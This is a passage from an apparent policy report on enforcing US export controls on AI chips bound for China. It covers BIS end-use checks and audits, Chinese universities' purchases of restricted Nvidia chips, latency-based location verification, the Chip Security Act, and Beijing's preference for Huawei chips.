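The government's own lists can be out of date too. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since 9 October 2025 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). It had added 465 entries in 2023. She also cited reports that BIS had declined to list more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks. BIS has since listed Megaspeed, but for much of the year an exporter could have searched the list correctly and still cleared a company that worried the government. For accelerators, the headquarters test still applies to such a company if its parent is openly Chinese.

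An audit then tests whether exporters do these checks. For every customer that buys more than a set number of chips, the exporter would upload a report from an accredited auditor or screening service. BIS's software would compare the reports with licences and shipping records to find customers with no report, and BIS staff would review the high-risk cases. Auditors would also look for "self-blinding", such as managers telling sales staff to discourage customers from saying what the chips are for. Under the knowledge standard, deliberate ignorance can help prove a violation.

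Exporters have a reason not to report a doubtful customer. Comparing their reports with shipping records should reveal a direct customer they left out, but not the buyers a reseller later sells to.

### What the customer does with the chips

In the simplest check on use, the customer declares its business, its planned computing jobs and where it will run them. An auditor then compares the declaration with company registers, annual reports and other public records. A small biology laboratory that orders enough computing to train a large language model would need to explain the order.

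A determined buyer can set up or acquire a company whose business would justify the order. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend this check for countries where the risk of diversion is low, or alongside other checks.

Audits of rented capacity use the cloud provider's own records. The provider works out how much computing each customer used:

Computing used = peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of use × number of chips

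It then compares the total with the customer's bills. If it can't measure the share of peak speed, it can assume a typical value or estimate it from the electricity used.

When Avellar and Grunewald wrote, BIS did not directly regulate cloud access, so they presented these audits as preparation for future rules. The audits now have an immediate use under the November 2026 rule on remote access. The rule's threshold, equivalent to about 760 H100s, applies to the number of chips a customer can use at one time, so an auditor cannot check compliance from total chip-hours for the quarter. A customer that rents 1,500 H100s for one month and none for the next two uses as many chip-hours as one that rents 500 for all three months, but only the first exceeds the threshold. The auditor would need the allocation logs, which record how many chips each customer had on a given day.

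A customer can also spread its work over several providers and stay below the limit at each. Catching this would require providers to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. The records would still show only how much computing a customer used, not what it was for. Some of the most dangerous uses, such as weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of computing.

### Why checks work differently inside China

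The United States negotiated for more than 15 years before China agreed to end-use checks, according to a 2000 Commerce Department release announcing the hundredth check. Most of those checks concerned high-performance computers. BIS continued to complain about a lack of cooperation, and in 2004 the two governments signed an agreement on procedures for the checks, according to FreightWaves' *China to ease stance on U.S. export end-use checks*.

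A rule issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2007) requires exporters to get an End-User Statement from China's Commerce Ministry for most licensed exports to China worth more than $50,000. A server with eight H200s would normally cost far more. The statement gives BIS a named buyer, but it comes from the same ministry that decides whether American officers may visit.

That ministry had not scheduled a single check for more than two years when BIS changed its policy on 7 October 2022, according to Matthew Axelrod, then the bureau's head of enforcement. Under the new policy, described in WSGR's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* (2022), a company that BIS could not check would face restrictions even if its government was to blame. BIS would first put the company on the Unverified List, for businesses whose legitimacy it cannot confirm, and then on the Entity List, which carries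 tighter restrictions.

BIS put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List at the same time, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory. It could move them to the Entity List as early as December if no check had taken place (Export Compliance Daily, 2022). Chinese companies began asking American officials to visit, Che reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Axelrod told senators that BIS had completed more than 90 checks in China within seven months (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China*, 2023). By January 2024 the total was above 130 (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change*, 2024).

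The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counts the checks after shipment that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong together:

| Fiscal year | Checks approved |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 |
| 2021 | 84 |
| 2022 | 62 |
| 2023 | 238 |
| 2024 | 174 |

The jump in fiscal year 2023, which began a week before the new policy, supports Axelrod's view that the threat of listing worked. The first three years seem to contradict him, but the count includes Hong Kong and checks that BIS approved but never carried out.

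BIS did not always follow up on the access it gained. Of the 642 checks in the table, the auditors found 99 still open in BIS's computer system. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, which concerned goods worth $1.75 million. BIS had missed its own deadlines for closing the other 76, half of them by more than a year. As a result, it had not put the Chinese parties in 13 unsatisfactory checks on its internal watch list, which triggers closer scrutiny of future licence applications. BIS's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The bureau accepted the auditors' recommendations but rejected their conclusion that its enforcement on China was inadequate, on the grounds that end-use checks are only one part of that work.

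The threat of listing works on companies that want to keep buying American goods, but it is much weaker against a company that buys smuggled chips, because that company has no licence to lose and no reason to agree to an inspection.

A smuggled chip in Ulanqab also has no declared site there. American records would place it elsewhere, perhaps in Malaysia or Taiwan, so officers in China would not know which building to ask to visit. They can check H200s that arrived under licence, but they need Beijing's approval, so they cannot make surprise visits. Under the 180-day limit, they can inspect a chip with a four-year working life during only about an eighth of that time.

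Inspections outside China are therefore more useful for finding smuggled chips. If a Malaysian data centre cannot show inspectors 5% of its Blackwell chips, BIS has a date, a buyer and a list of serial numbers to investigate, though it doesn't know where the chips went.

Requiring companies to return chips at short notice might work better than visits for licensed H200s in China. BIS could make this a condition of the licence, and a company in Ulanqab could get a chip to the US embassy in Beijing within hours. Returning the chip would show that the company still had access to it, but not who had been using it. The Chinese government could also forbid companies to take part.

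A House committee considers meaningful checks impossible and has called on the Commerce Department to renegotiate the agreement on visits or restrict exports to China further, according to *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach*. BIS could refuse licences for the H200 until its officers get better access, which gives Washington something to bargain with. But Beijing may not concede much for the chip, since it has banned foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres.

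### How many checks BIS can make

BIS made 2,988 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, counting visits before and after shipment. It had 11 export control officers abroad at the time, who did most of the checks. If they had done all of them, each would have made about 136 a year, or two to three a week. In fiscal year 2024 officers made more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries, according to a proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026).

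In June 2025 BIS had 12 officers overseas and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). It has since roughly doubled the number of officers it has overseas and now wants 65, who could make about 8,800 checks a year at the earlier rate per officer.

BIS requested $303 million for fiscal year 2026 and received $235 million from Congress, according to Torres Trade Law. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to Congress, BIS head Kessler (2026) said that $301 million of the 2027 request would go to the enforcement unit, up from $122 million. At the price of Megaspeed's imports, $122 million would buy about 2,700 GB300 chips. The unit would grow from 299 positions to 669.

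Kessler also said BIS had raised its total penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Large fines can deter established companies even when checks are rare, though brokers' shell companies have much less to lose.

Adding officers would help less if the bureau did not also improve how it chooses what to inspect. The Inspector General's auditors interviewed the eight specialists who selected the checks for Russia and Belarus. One searched transactions up to 12 months old, while another went back five years. Most did not know or use the bureau's main guidelines for choosing high-risk shipments. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, a task a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". In 111 of the 157 cases the auditors examined, the central system lacked supporting documents, such as shipping records and evidence from the visit.

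BIS agreed to write clearer procedures and said it was already working on automated tools, but it refused to calculate how many high-risk shipments it should check. It argued that a target would push officers to hurry. The auditors replied that BIS already sets yearly targets for its checks.

BIS also objected to comparing its checks with all US exports, most of which fall outside its jurisdiction. The objection is fair, and the share of accelerator shipments that BIS checks would be a better measure of its work on AI chips.

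### What university purchases show

In November 2026, journalists found restricted chips in China without site visits or Beijing's permission. At least six Chinese universities on the US blacklist had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, according to a CNN investigation quoted in Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). Two of them, both known for their military ties, had done so within the previous few months.

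Baptista (2026) described one such buyer for Reuters in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research related to military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it reported buying two H200s for its management school from a little-known local company for 874,700 yuan ($123,000).

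The university had also rented Nvidia chips from Chinese companies under five contracts that year. Under each of two contracts, its cybersecurity school paid about 441,000 yuan to use a server with eight H200s for seven months. That is about 11 yuan per chip-hour, close to the 10 yuan that another institution's supplier listed for H800s. The similar prices suggest that suppliers treat such rentals as an ordinary service.

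Baptista reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026, which covered several institutions:

| Buyer | Chips | Price (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 2 H200s | 874,700 |
| Shenzhen University | 3 H100s | 769,800 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 1 H100, in a server | 355,000 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 4 A100s | 344,000 |
| Beihang University | 4 A800s | 489,000 |
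| A public institution in Shenzhen | 6 A100s | 484,800 |

These purchases total 20 chips, too few to notice in a cluster like VNET's in Ulanqab. They still matter legally because a listing applies to any quantity. Selling even one H200 to Northwestern Polytechnical requires a licence that BIS would normally refuse, even if the management school would use it only to forecast exam results. An investigator can therefore show a probable violation by the seller without proving military use.

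It is less clear whether renting A800s to the university broke any American rule. Recipients of licensed H200s must promise to keep blacklisted organisations from using them, but a Chinese company that imported A800s before the 2023 ban never had to.

The records are weak evidence of military use. They list the department that bought the chips and sometimes the purpose. The cybersecurity school wanted to adapt AI models and train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Another institute at the university rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow. Engineers use such simulations for missiles and fighter aircraft, but also for bridges and pumps. Chips bought for a management school could also be moved to a missile laboratory on the same campus without any new public record.

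Procurement records are better evidence that the chips exist. Chinese law requires public buyers to verify, before announcing a winner, that the supplier can fulfil the order. An award is therefore more convincing than a call for bids, though it does not prove delivery. The search covers only organisations that publish their purchases, so it cannot measure how many chips the armed forces or private companies have.

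The records contain little about where the chips came from. The two H200s might have entered China under licence and then reached the university through an unlawful resale, or smugglers might have brought them in. Nvidia could probably tell which if it had the serial numbers. The suppliers also disclosed little about where the rented servers were, so an enforcer who knew the customer, the price and the chip model would still not know whether to look in Xi'an or Inner Mongolia.

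## Locating a chip by the delay of its replies

An enforcer can estimate a running chip's location without entering a building by timing its reply to a message. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a computer in Singapore within a few milliseconds cannot be in Ulanqab. Brass and Aarne worked out the method for AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank IAPS. Avellar and Grunewald give the method their top rating for effectiveness and count it among the least intrusive checks.

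Satellite navigation is hard to rely on for locating chips because its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and a smuggler could fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

### How the timing works

The method needs a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, and a chip that can prove its identity with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it. This proof is called attestation. The test has four steps:

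1. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge, a random number that it has never used before, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back immediately.
3. The server stops the clock and uses the chip's public key to check that the signature is genuine.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

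Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot replay an old reply. The signature prevents another computer near the server from answering in the chip's place, provided the key has never left the chip.

The conversion in the last step is simple:

Greatest distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

The round-trip time is halved because the signal travels to the chip and back. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for 100 kilometres of distance. Fibre speed is realistic for most internet traffic, but radio and satellite links carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, which is about 300 kilometres per millisecond. An enforcer who wants a limit that holds for any technology should use the vacuum speed, which raises the allowance to 150 kilometres and makes the circle's radius 50% larger.

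The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables take detours, network equipment delays messages, and the chip needs time to sign. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), a study of how browsers could check where a website's server is, cites earlier findings that the edge of the network adds the equivalent of about 5 milliseconds. At fibre speed, 5 extra milliseconds in the round trip would add 500 kilometres to the limit, however close the chip is. Congestion can only add time, so the server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result.

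Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must lie inside every circle. The 2016 design uses three servers that surround the claimed location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes the same kind of triangulation for AI chips. A landmark in the same town would be more precise, since a reply within 0.1 milliseconds means the chip is at most 10 kilometres away, given the speed of signals in fibre.

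*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test of this reasoning on a cloud chip. The measured times were consistent with the chip's true location and ruled out 9 of 11 false locations around the world.

### Examples from Beijing and Singapore

Suppose a landmark server in Beijing receives a valid reply after 4.2 milliseconds, the round-trip time to Ulanqab over a dedicated line. At fibre speed, the chip is at most ½ × 4.2 × 200 = 420 kilometres away. That range includes Ulanqab, but also Tianjin, Zhangjiakou and Beijing itself. A circle of that radius lies entirely within China and its coastal waters, so the reply would show which country the chip is in but not which city. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit is 630 kilometres and the circle includes a corner of Mongolia.

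A server in Singapore would be more useful against smuggling, because many diverted chips have a declared address in Southeast Asia. Ulanqab is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 45 milliseconds to reply over fibre. A chip in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore, can reply in a few milliseconds.

| Chip | Landmark server | Approximate distance | Fastest reply in fibre | Fastest reply at vacuum speed |
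|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Johor | Singapore | 50 km | 0.5 ms | 0.3 ms |
| Hainan island | Singapore | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Ulanqab | Singapore | 4,500 km | 45 ms | 30 ms |
| Ulanqab | Beijing | 300 km | 3 ms | 2 ms |
| Xi'an | Beijing | 910 km | 9.1 ms | 6.1 ms |

If the server in Singapore accepted only replies that arrived within 13 milliseconds, every chip that passed would be outside mainland China, whatever network its owner used, because even Hainan, the closest Chinese province, is too far away for a chip to reply in that time. A chip in Johor could pass even with 5 milliseconds of extra delay. A chip in Bangkok, more than 1,400 kilometres from Singapore, might well fail even if it were in its approved location, so Thailand would need its own landmark server.

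A fast reply therefore proves that a chip is near, but a nearby chip can also reply slowly. This makes the method better at confirming that a chip is in its authorised country than at finding one that has left.

The same limitation applies inside China. If an H200 licensed for Ulanqab moved to a university in Xi'an, it could no longer answer a server in Beijing within 4.2 milliseconds. The slower replies would be grounds for questioning the owner, who might blame a change in the network. Selling the chip to a neighbour in Ulanqab would also require a licence, but the sale would not change the timing. The Beijing server would also have to operate under Chinese law, and the government could refuse to allow it.

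### The prototype, the cost and Nvidia's software

Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a rudimentary prototype of the method for Nvidia's H100. The H100 went on sale before Brass and Aarne published their proposal, which suggests that the method doesn't require a new chip design. In 2025 Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already built into Nvidia's products. Independent experts whom Reuters consulted agreed.

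To use the method widely, chip designers would issue a firmware update (a new version of the basic software that runs the chip) and set up landmark servers in or near the main data-centre regions. BIS could then ask exporters or users to run the test periodically. Avellar and Grunewald, using Brass and Aarne's estimates, put the cost at under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The top of that range would buy about 280 of the chips that Megaspeed imported in November 2025, and is less than 2% of the value of all the chips it imported that month.

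Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing location software of this kind. According to Parameter, the software measures delays between the chips in a data centre and servers that Nvidia runs, and combines them with cryptographically protected data from the chips to estimate where the chips are. It does not track them in real time. Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia reportedly plans to introduce the software on Blackwell chips, so it would not initially cover the H200s that Washington now licenses for China.

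Operators choose whether to install Nvidia's software. An honest cloud company in Malaysia might install it to reassure its suppliers or to keep track of its own equipment, while a company with smuggled chips would not. BIS could change this by making location reports a condition of export licences.

### Ways to mislead the method

A chip's owner can slow its replies, for example by sending them along a longer route. This enlarges the circle in which the chip might be, so it can hide the chip's location but can't make a distant chip look close. An unusually fast connection can make a chip look closer than it is if the enforcer assumed ordinary internet delays. The main argument for using the wider circle, based on the speed of light in a vacuum, is that no connection can carry a signal faster than that.

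Stealing the key would be a more serious attack. If someone extracted it from a chip and put it in a computer near the landmark, that computer's replies would carry a valid signature and arrive on time while the chip was in another country. Scher and Thiergart (2024), who had governments in mind as opponents, call protecting the key the main security issue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and say chips will probably need better defences against tampering. A broker who resells servers may not have the skills to extract a key, but a state-backed laboratory in China with thousands of smuggled chips to study might.

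Researchers have proposed two kinds of protection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends physical barriers that make the key harder to extract. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel instead propose recognising each chip by small peculiarities of its hardware, which are harder for a thief to copy than a key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

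The landmarks also have to be trustworthy. Anyone who takes control of one can report false times without touching the chip or the network. Landmarks can also be wrong by mistake. In the 2026 cloud test, one of the 169 measuring points that responded reported a round trip of under a millisecond, which was physically impossible given how far away its registered location was. Its operator had probably registered the wrong location. The other measurements exposed the error, which would have been harder to spot with only two or three landmarks.

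Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing many landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion and registering each chip at a specific site. Without such a register, a valid reply from Johor would show that a particular chip is in or near Johor, but not whether it belongs there.

### What silence can prove

The method works only on chips that are switched on, online and equipped to answer. A server in a shipping container or a warehouse cannot respond, so the test cannot detect a diversion while it is happening. A company can also run a cluster with no outside connection, or block the traffic to the landmark servers. Many of the older Nvidia chips in Inner Mongolia arrived before anyone proposed the feature, and their owners have little reason to install it now.

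A missing reply on its own is weak evidence of smuggling, because chips also stop replying when they break, lose power or sit in storage. Suppose a country has 10,000 registered chips, and smugglers have diverted 100 that never reply. If 5% of the other 9,900 fail to reply on a given day for ordinary reasons, that adds 495 chips. Only 100 of the 595 chips that don't reply, or 17%, are in the wrong place.

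Now suppose that owners get a month to repair or reconnect their chips, and that only 0.5% of the chips that were not diverted are still silent at the end. That leaves about 50 ordinary failures and the 100 diverted chips, so two-thirds of the silent chips have been diverted. These percentages are invented, but they show why a deadline matters. A long silence that the owner can't explain is a good reason to send an inspector, although it does not reveal where the chip went.

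A failure to answer can count against an owner only if the owner is required to answer. If BIS required a first report within, say, 60 days of delivery, a company could not keep claiming that its chips were waiting in a warehouse. The dummy servers that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case could not have signed a challenge, even if they could have fooled someone who read the labels. With a 60-day deadline, missing reports would have alerted officials by mid-July 2025 to a problem with servers shipped in mid-May, a month before the company's auditors arrived and five months before the government's inspectors did.

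A buyer of smuggled chips never accepted a duty to report on them. If DeepSeek has Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia, the missing reports would show up only in the records of the chips' last lawful owner, and only if that company was supposed to report.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering such a duty since May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton, chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Chip Security Act that month, and Foster and other lawmakers introduced a corresponding House bill, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The House bill, introduced on 15 May, originally gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification for exported AI chips, according to Legis1.

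The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill on 26 March 2026, one week after prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro charges. Legis1 records the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. The bill had support from both parties.

The revisions gave the Commerce Department more time and more choice. A House amendment from August 2025, published by the US House of Representatives (2025), still required a mechanism "that permits location verification", but extended the deadline to one year. By June 2026, when Representative Bill Huizenga offered the text as an addition to the annual defence bill, the requirement was for any mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip has gone illegally to a country of concern. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print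 119–33* (2026) gives several options:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site;
- written assurances that every chip is accounted for, from an American-based company that controls the chips or another party that the Commerce Secretary considers reliable;
- signals to a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- other mechanisms, or combinations, that the Secretary finds convincing.

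Under this wording, the Secretary could satisfy the law without any timing of replies, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, the Secretary might require only written assurances from an American cloud provider in Malaysia, but require a local competitor to install location software. The Secretary could also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they burdened American competitiveness too heavily.

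The amendment would give the Secretary a year to issue a final rule. That rule could require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism still fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip has stayed out of countries of concern. Owners would then have to explain why a chip had not replied. BIS could also keep a register of each chip's location and current user, which Avellar and Grunewald consider necessary.

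The duty would begin when someone exported or reexported a chip, or transferred it within a foreign country. It would not cover chips already abroad until someone lawfully moved or sold them. If the June wording became law at the end of 2026, exporters could ship Blackwell chips to Malaysia without such a mechanism for most of 2027.

Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects to this delay in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so a company could prepare for them. The objection to the delay is strong because a chip's useful life is only about four years. But BIS has no accredited auditors and Nvidia's software is new, so a rule with a very short deadline might have relied mostly on written assurances.

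By mid-July 2026 the Act was due to be part of a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill, according to a news report reproduced in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. Senate Democrats had just blocked debate on that bill for unrelated reasons, including its cost. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

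Five days later a senior House Republican released the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026), a bill of more than 4,000 pages. It includes the Chip Security Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The same article relays a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) wrote that the House could vote that week, and attributed the measures' momentum partly to the scandal over Megaspeed and Nvidia's chief executive. When the text came out, the bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

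### The dispute over hidden controls

The chip industry's first objection was practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers seem to have been more confident. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says company representatives responded "yeah, of course we can do this" when he discussed the details with them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The H100 prototype and Nvidia's work on its own software support Foster's account, but they don't show that the method would work reliably on millions of chips whose owners may be trying to defeat it.

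Nvidia's security objection is harder to dismiss. The company summed up its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. If Nvidia built either into its chips, a hacker or hostile government that found it could attack every data centre that used them, including American ones.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. A year later Beijing also attacked the chip bills in Congress as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

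Supporters reply that the Act does not require any of this. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, overstates the protection when it says that the text "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The US House of Representatives' June text says only that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing (making a chip work only in certain places), that would meaningfully undermine cybersecurity, or that need physical changes to hardware. This removes one legal basis for a kill switch but does not ban one, and another clause says that the bill does not affect the government's other enforcement powers.

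The technical reply is better, because timing a signed message requires no power to read a customer's data or stop the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a version of the test in which the chip measures its own distance from the landmarks and reports only that it is in a permitted area. A data-centre operator could then satisfy BIS without disclosing even the chip's approximate position.

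The suspicion still has some basis in what American supporters have proposed. Foster's 2025 plan was to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. Brass and Aarne wrote that regulators might one day remotely lock chips located in restricted places. Congress dropped disabling chips, but a location check would supply the information that such a lock needs. A Chinese buyer also has to trust that Nvidia's firmware does only what the company says it does, which an American statute cannot prove.

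Independent experts could settle part of the argument by examining the code and the messages that leave the chip. Washington would still have to persuade Beijing to let Chinese operators answer American landmark servers. If Beijing refused, BIS could deny further licences for chips bound for Ulanqab but would learn nothing new about the chips already there.

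## What enforcement by location has changed in the inland clusters

American officials have not publicly documented any restricted chips in Inner Mongolia, let alone removed any. Any effect of the controls on the inland clusters should therefore show mainly in which chips their owners buy. The largest order now planned there is for Chinese chips, though US rules are only part of the reason.

### DeepSeek's planned site in Ulanqab

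DeepSeek is building a data centre of about one gigawatt in Ulanqab that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. The company reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips there. DeepSeek has not confirmed the site or the chip order.

If those dates are right, this cannot be the data centre that an American official said in February 2026 held DeepSeek's Blackwell chips. The official must have meant another site in the region or been mistaken.

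The combined rated computing speed of 160,000 of these chips equals that of about 81,000 H100s, less than Epoch AI's estimate for VNET's existing campus in the same city. If each chip draws about as much power as Huawei's older 910C, the chips would use around a quarter of the site's gigawatt. That fits TechNode's account that the order covers only part of the eventual capacity.

DeepSeek wants Huawei's 950DT chips for inference (running finished models for users) and has no current plans to train models on them. 快科技's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026) notes that Huawei designed the 950DT with training in mind. It also reports that shortages of high-end memory and other parts limit Huawei to a few hundred thousand 950DTs in 2026. Huawei must also supply other customers, so DeepSeek's order could take more than a year to fill.

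Other companies want the same family of chips. Before DeepSeek released V4 in April, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's 950PR, a related model, and the chip's price had risen 20% in a few weeks, according to The Information. After the release, all three discussed new orders with Huawei, according to Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026).

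### Beijing's rules and power discounts

In autumn 2025 Chinese regulators told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. According to *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today, developers of projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along. One private company in a north-western province that had planned to use Nvidia chips put its project on hold before breaking ground.

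The rule could affect many privately owned sites, because most Chinese data centres have received some state money. Reuters' sources did not know whether it applied nationwide. By June 2026 Beijing was also drafting a five-year, $295 billion plan for a national network of AI data centres with 80% Chinese technology, according to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026).

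Technology companies had complained that Chinese chips used more electricity than Nvidia's. Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia responded with subsidies that cut some large data centres' power bills by up to half, according to Harici's *China offers deep energy subsidies to boost domestic AI chip industry*. Only sites that use Chinese chips qualify (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips*).

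To apply that condition properly, local officials need to know which chips a data centre contains. Inner Mongolia's government may therefore have much of the information that American enforcers lack.

### How many H200s arrived

Nvidia's H200 is the best test of Beijing's own policy because the United States has been willing to license it for China since January 2026. The United States approved far more H200s than reached Chinese data centres.

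| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to sell | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved | More than 879,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | About 600,000 H200s |
| Beijing's possible total allowance, as reported in July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 H200s |
| Delivered to mainland China | About 10,000 H200s to each of several large internet companies |

The first two figures come from licence records in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), which Mast released in November. The committee objects that BIS approved sales to Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. That list is separate from the Entity List, so the approvals did not necessarily breach the H200 rule. The committee also says that some of Nvidia's applications relied on companies that might be fronts for smuggling.

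In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the number of chips shipped so far was "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries by August, after Beijing began approving imports case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

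According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, most of those chips would have to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the power to run them. The 600,000 chips in storage would need about 870 megawatts, roughly four times the estimated capacity of VNET's campus. Inner Mongolia has sites that could supply that much, but Beijing has not approved importing that many chips.

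Chinese officials told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese chips for inference. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report, says small quantities also reached the mainland through intermediaries.

Nvidia's accounts support the low delivery figures. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October. An eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan in China a year earlier, or roughly $37,000 a chip. At that price, $2.4 billion buys about 65,000 chips. Nvidia probably charged less, so the true number may be higher. But if the revenue covered all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, they would have cost only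 $4,000 each. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of them as sales, or the stockpile estimate may be too high.

Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, did not say why or for how long. The company also left these sales out of its forecast for the next quarter, according to Betz (2026), *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

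Chinese companies still want Nvidia chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that US rules allow. The combined list price is above $35 billion. If Nvidia delivers the cards, many Chinese data centres could contain new, lawful Nvidia hardware.

### How Huawei's chips compare

The table uses the manufacturers' specifications and the same power allowances as Epoch AI's estimates. Power per H100e is the electricity needed to match one H100's computing speed.

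| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 3,200 | 1.80 kW |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | 4,000 | No comparable figure |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | 1.45 kW |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | 0.89 kW |

The newer 950DT has a lower TPP than the 910C, but it can read its memory faster. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed for inference, because a chip has to read a large share of the model's weights to produce each new piece of text but does relatively little calculation with them. This may help explain why DeepSeek would use the 950DT to run models.

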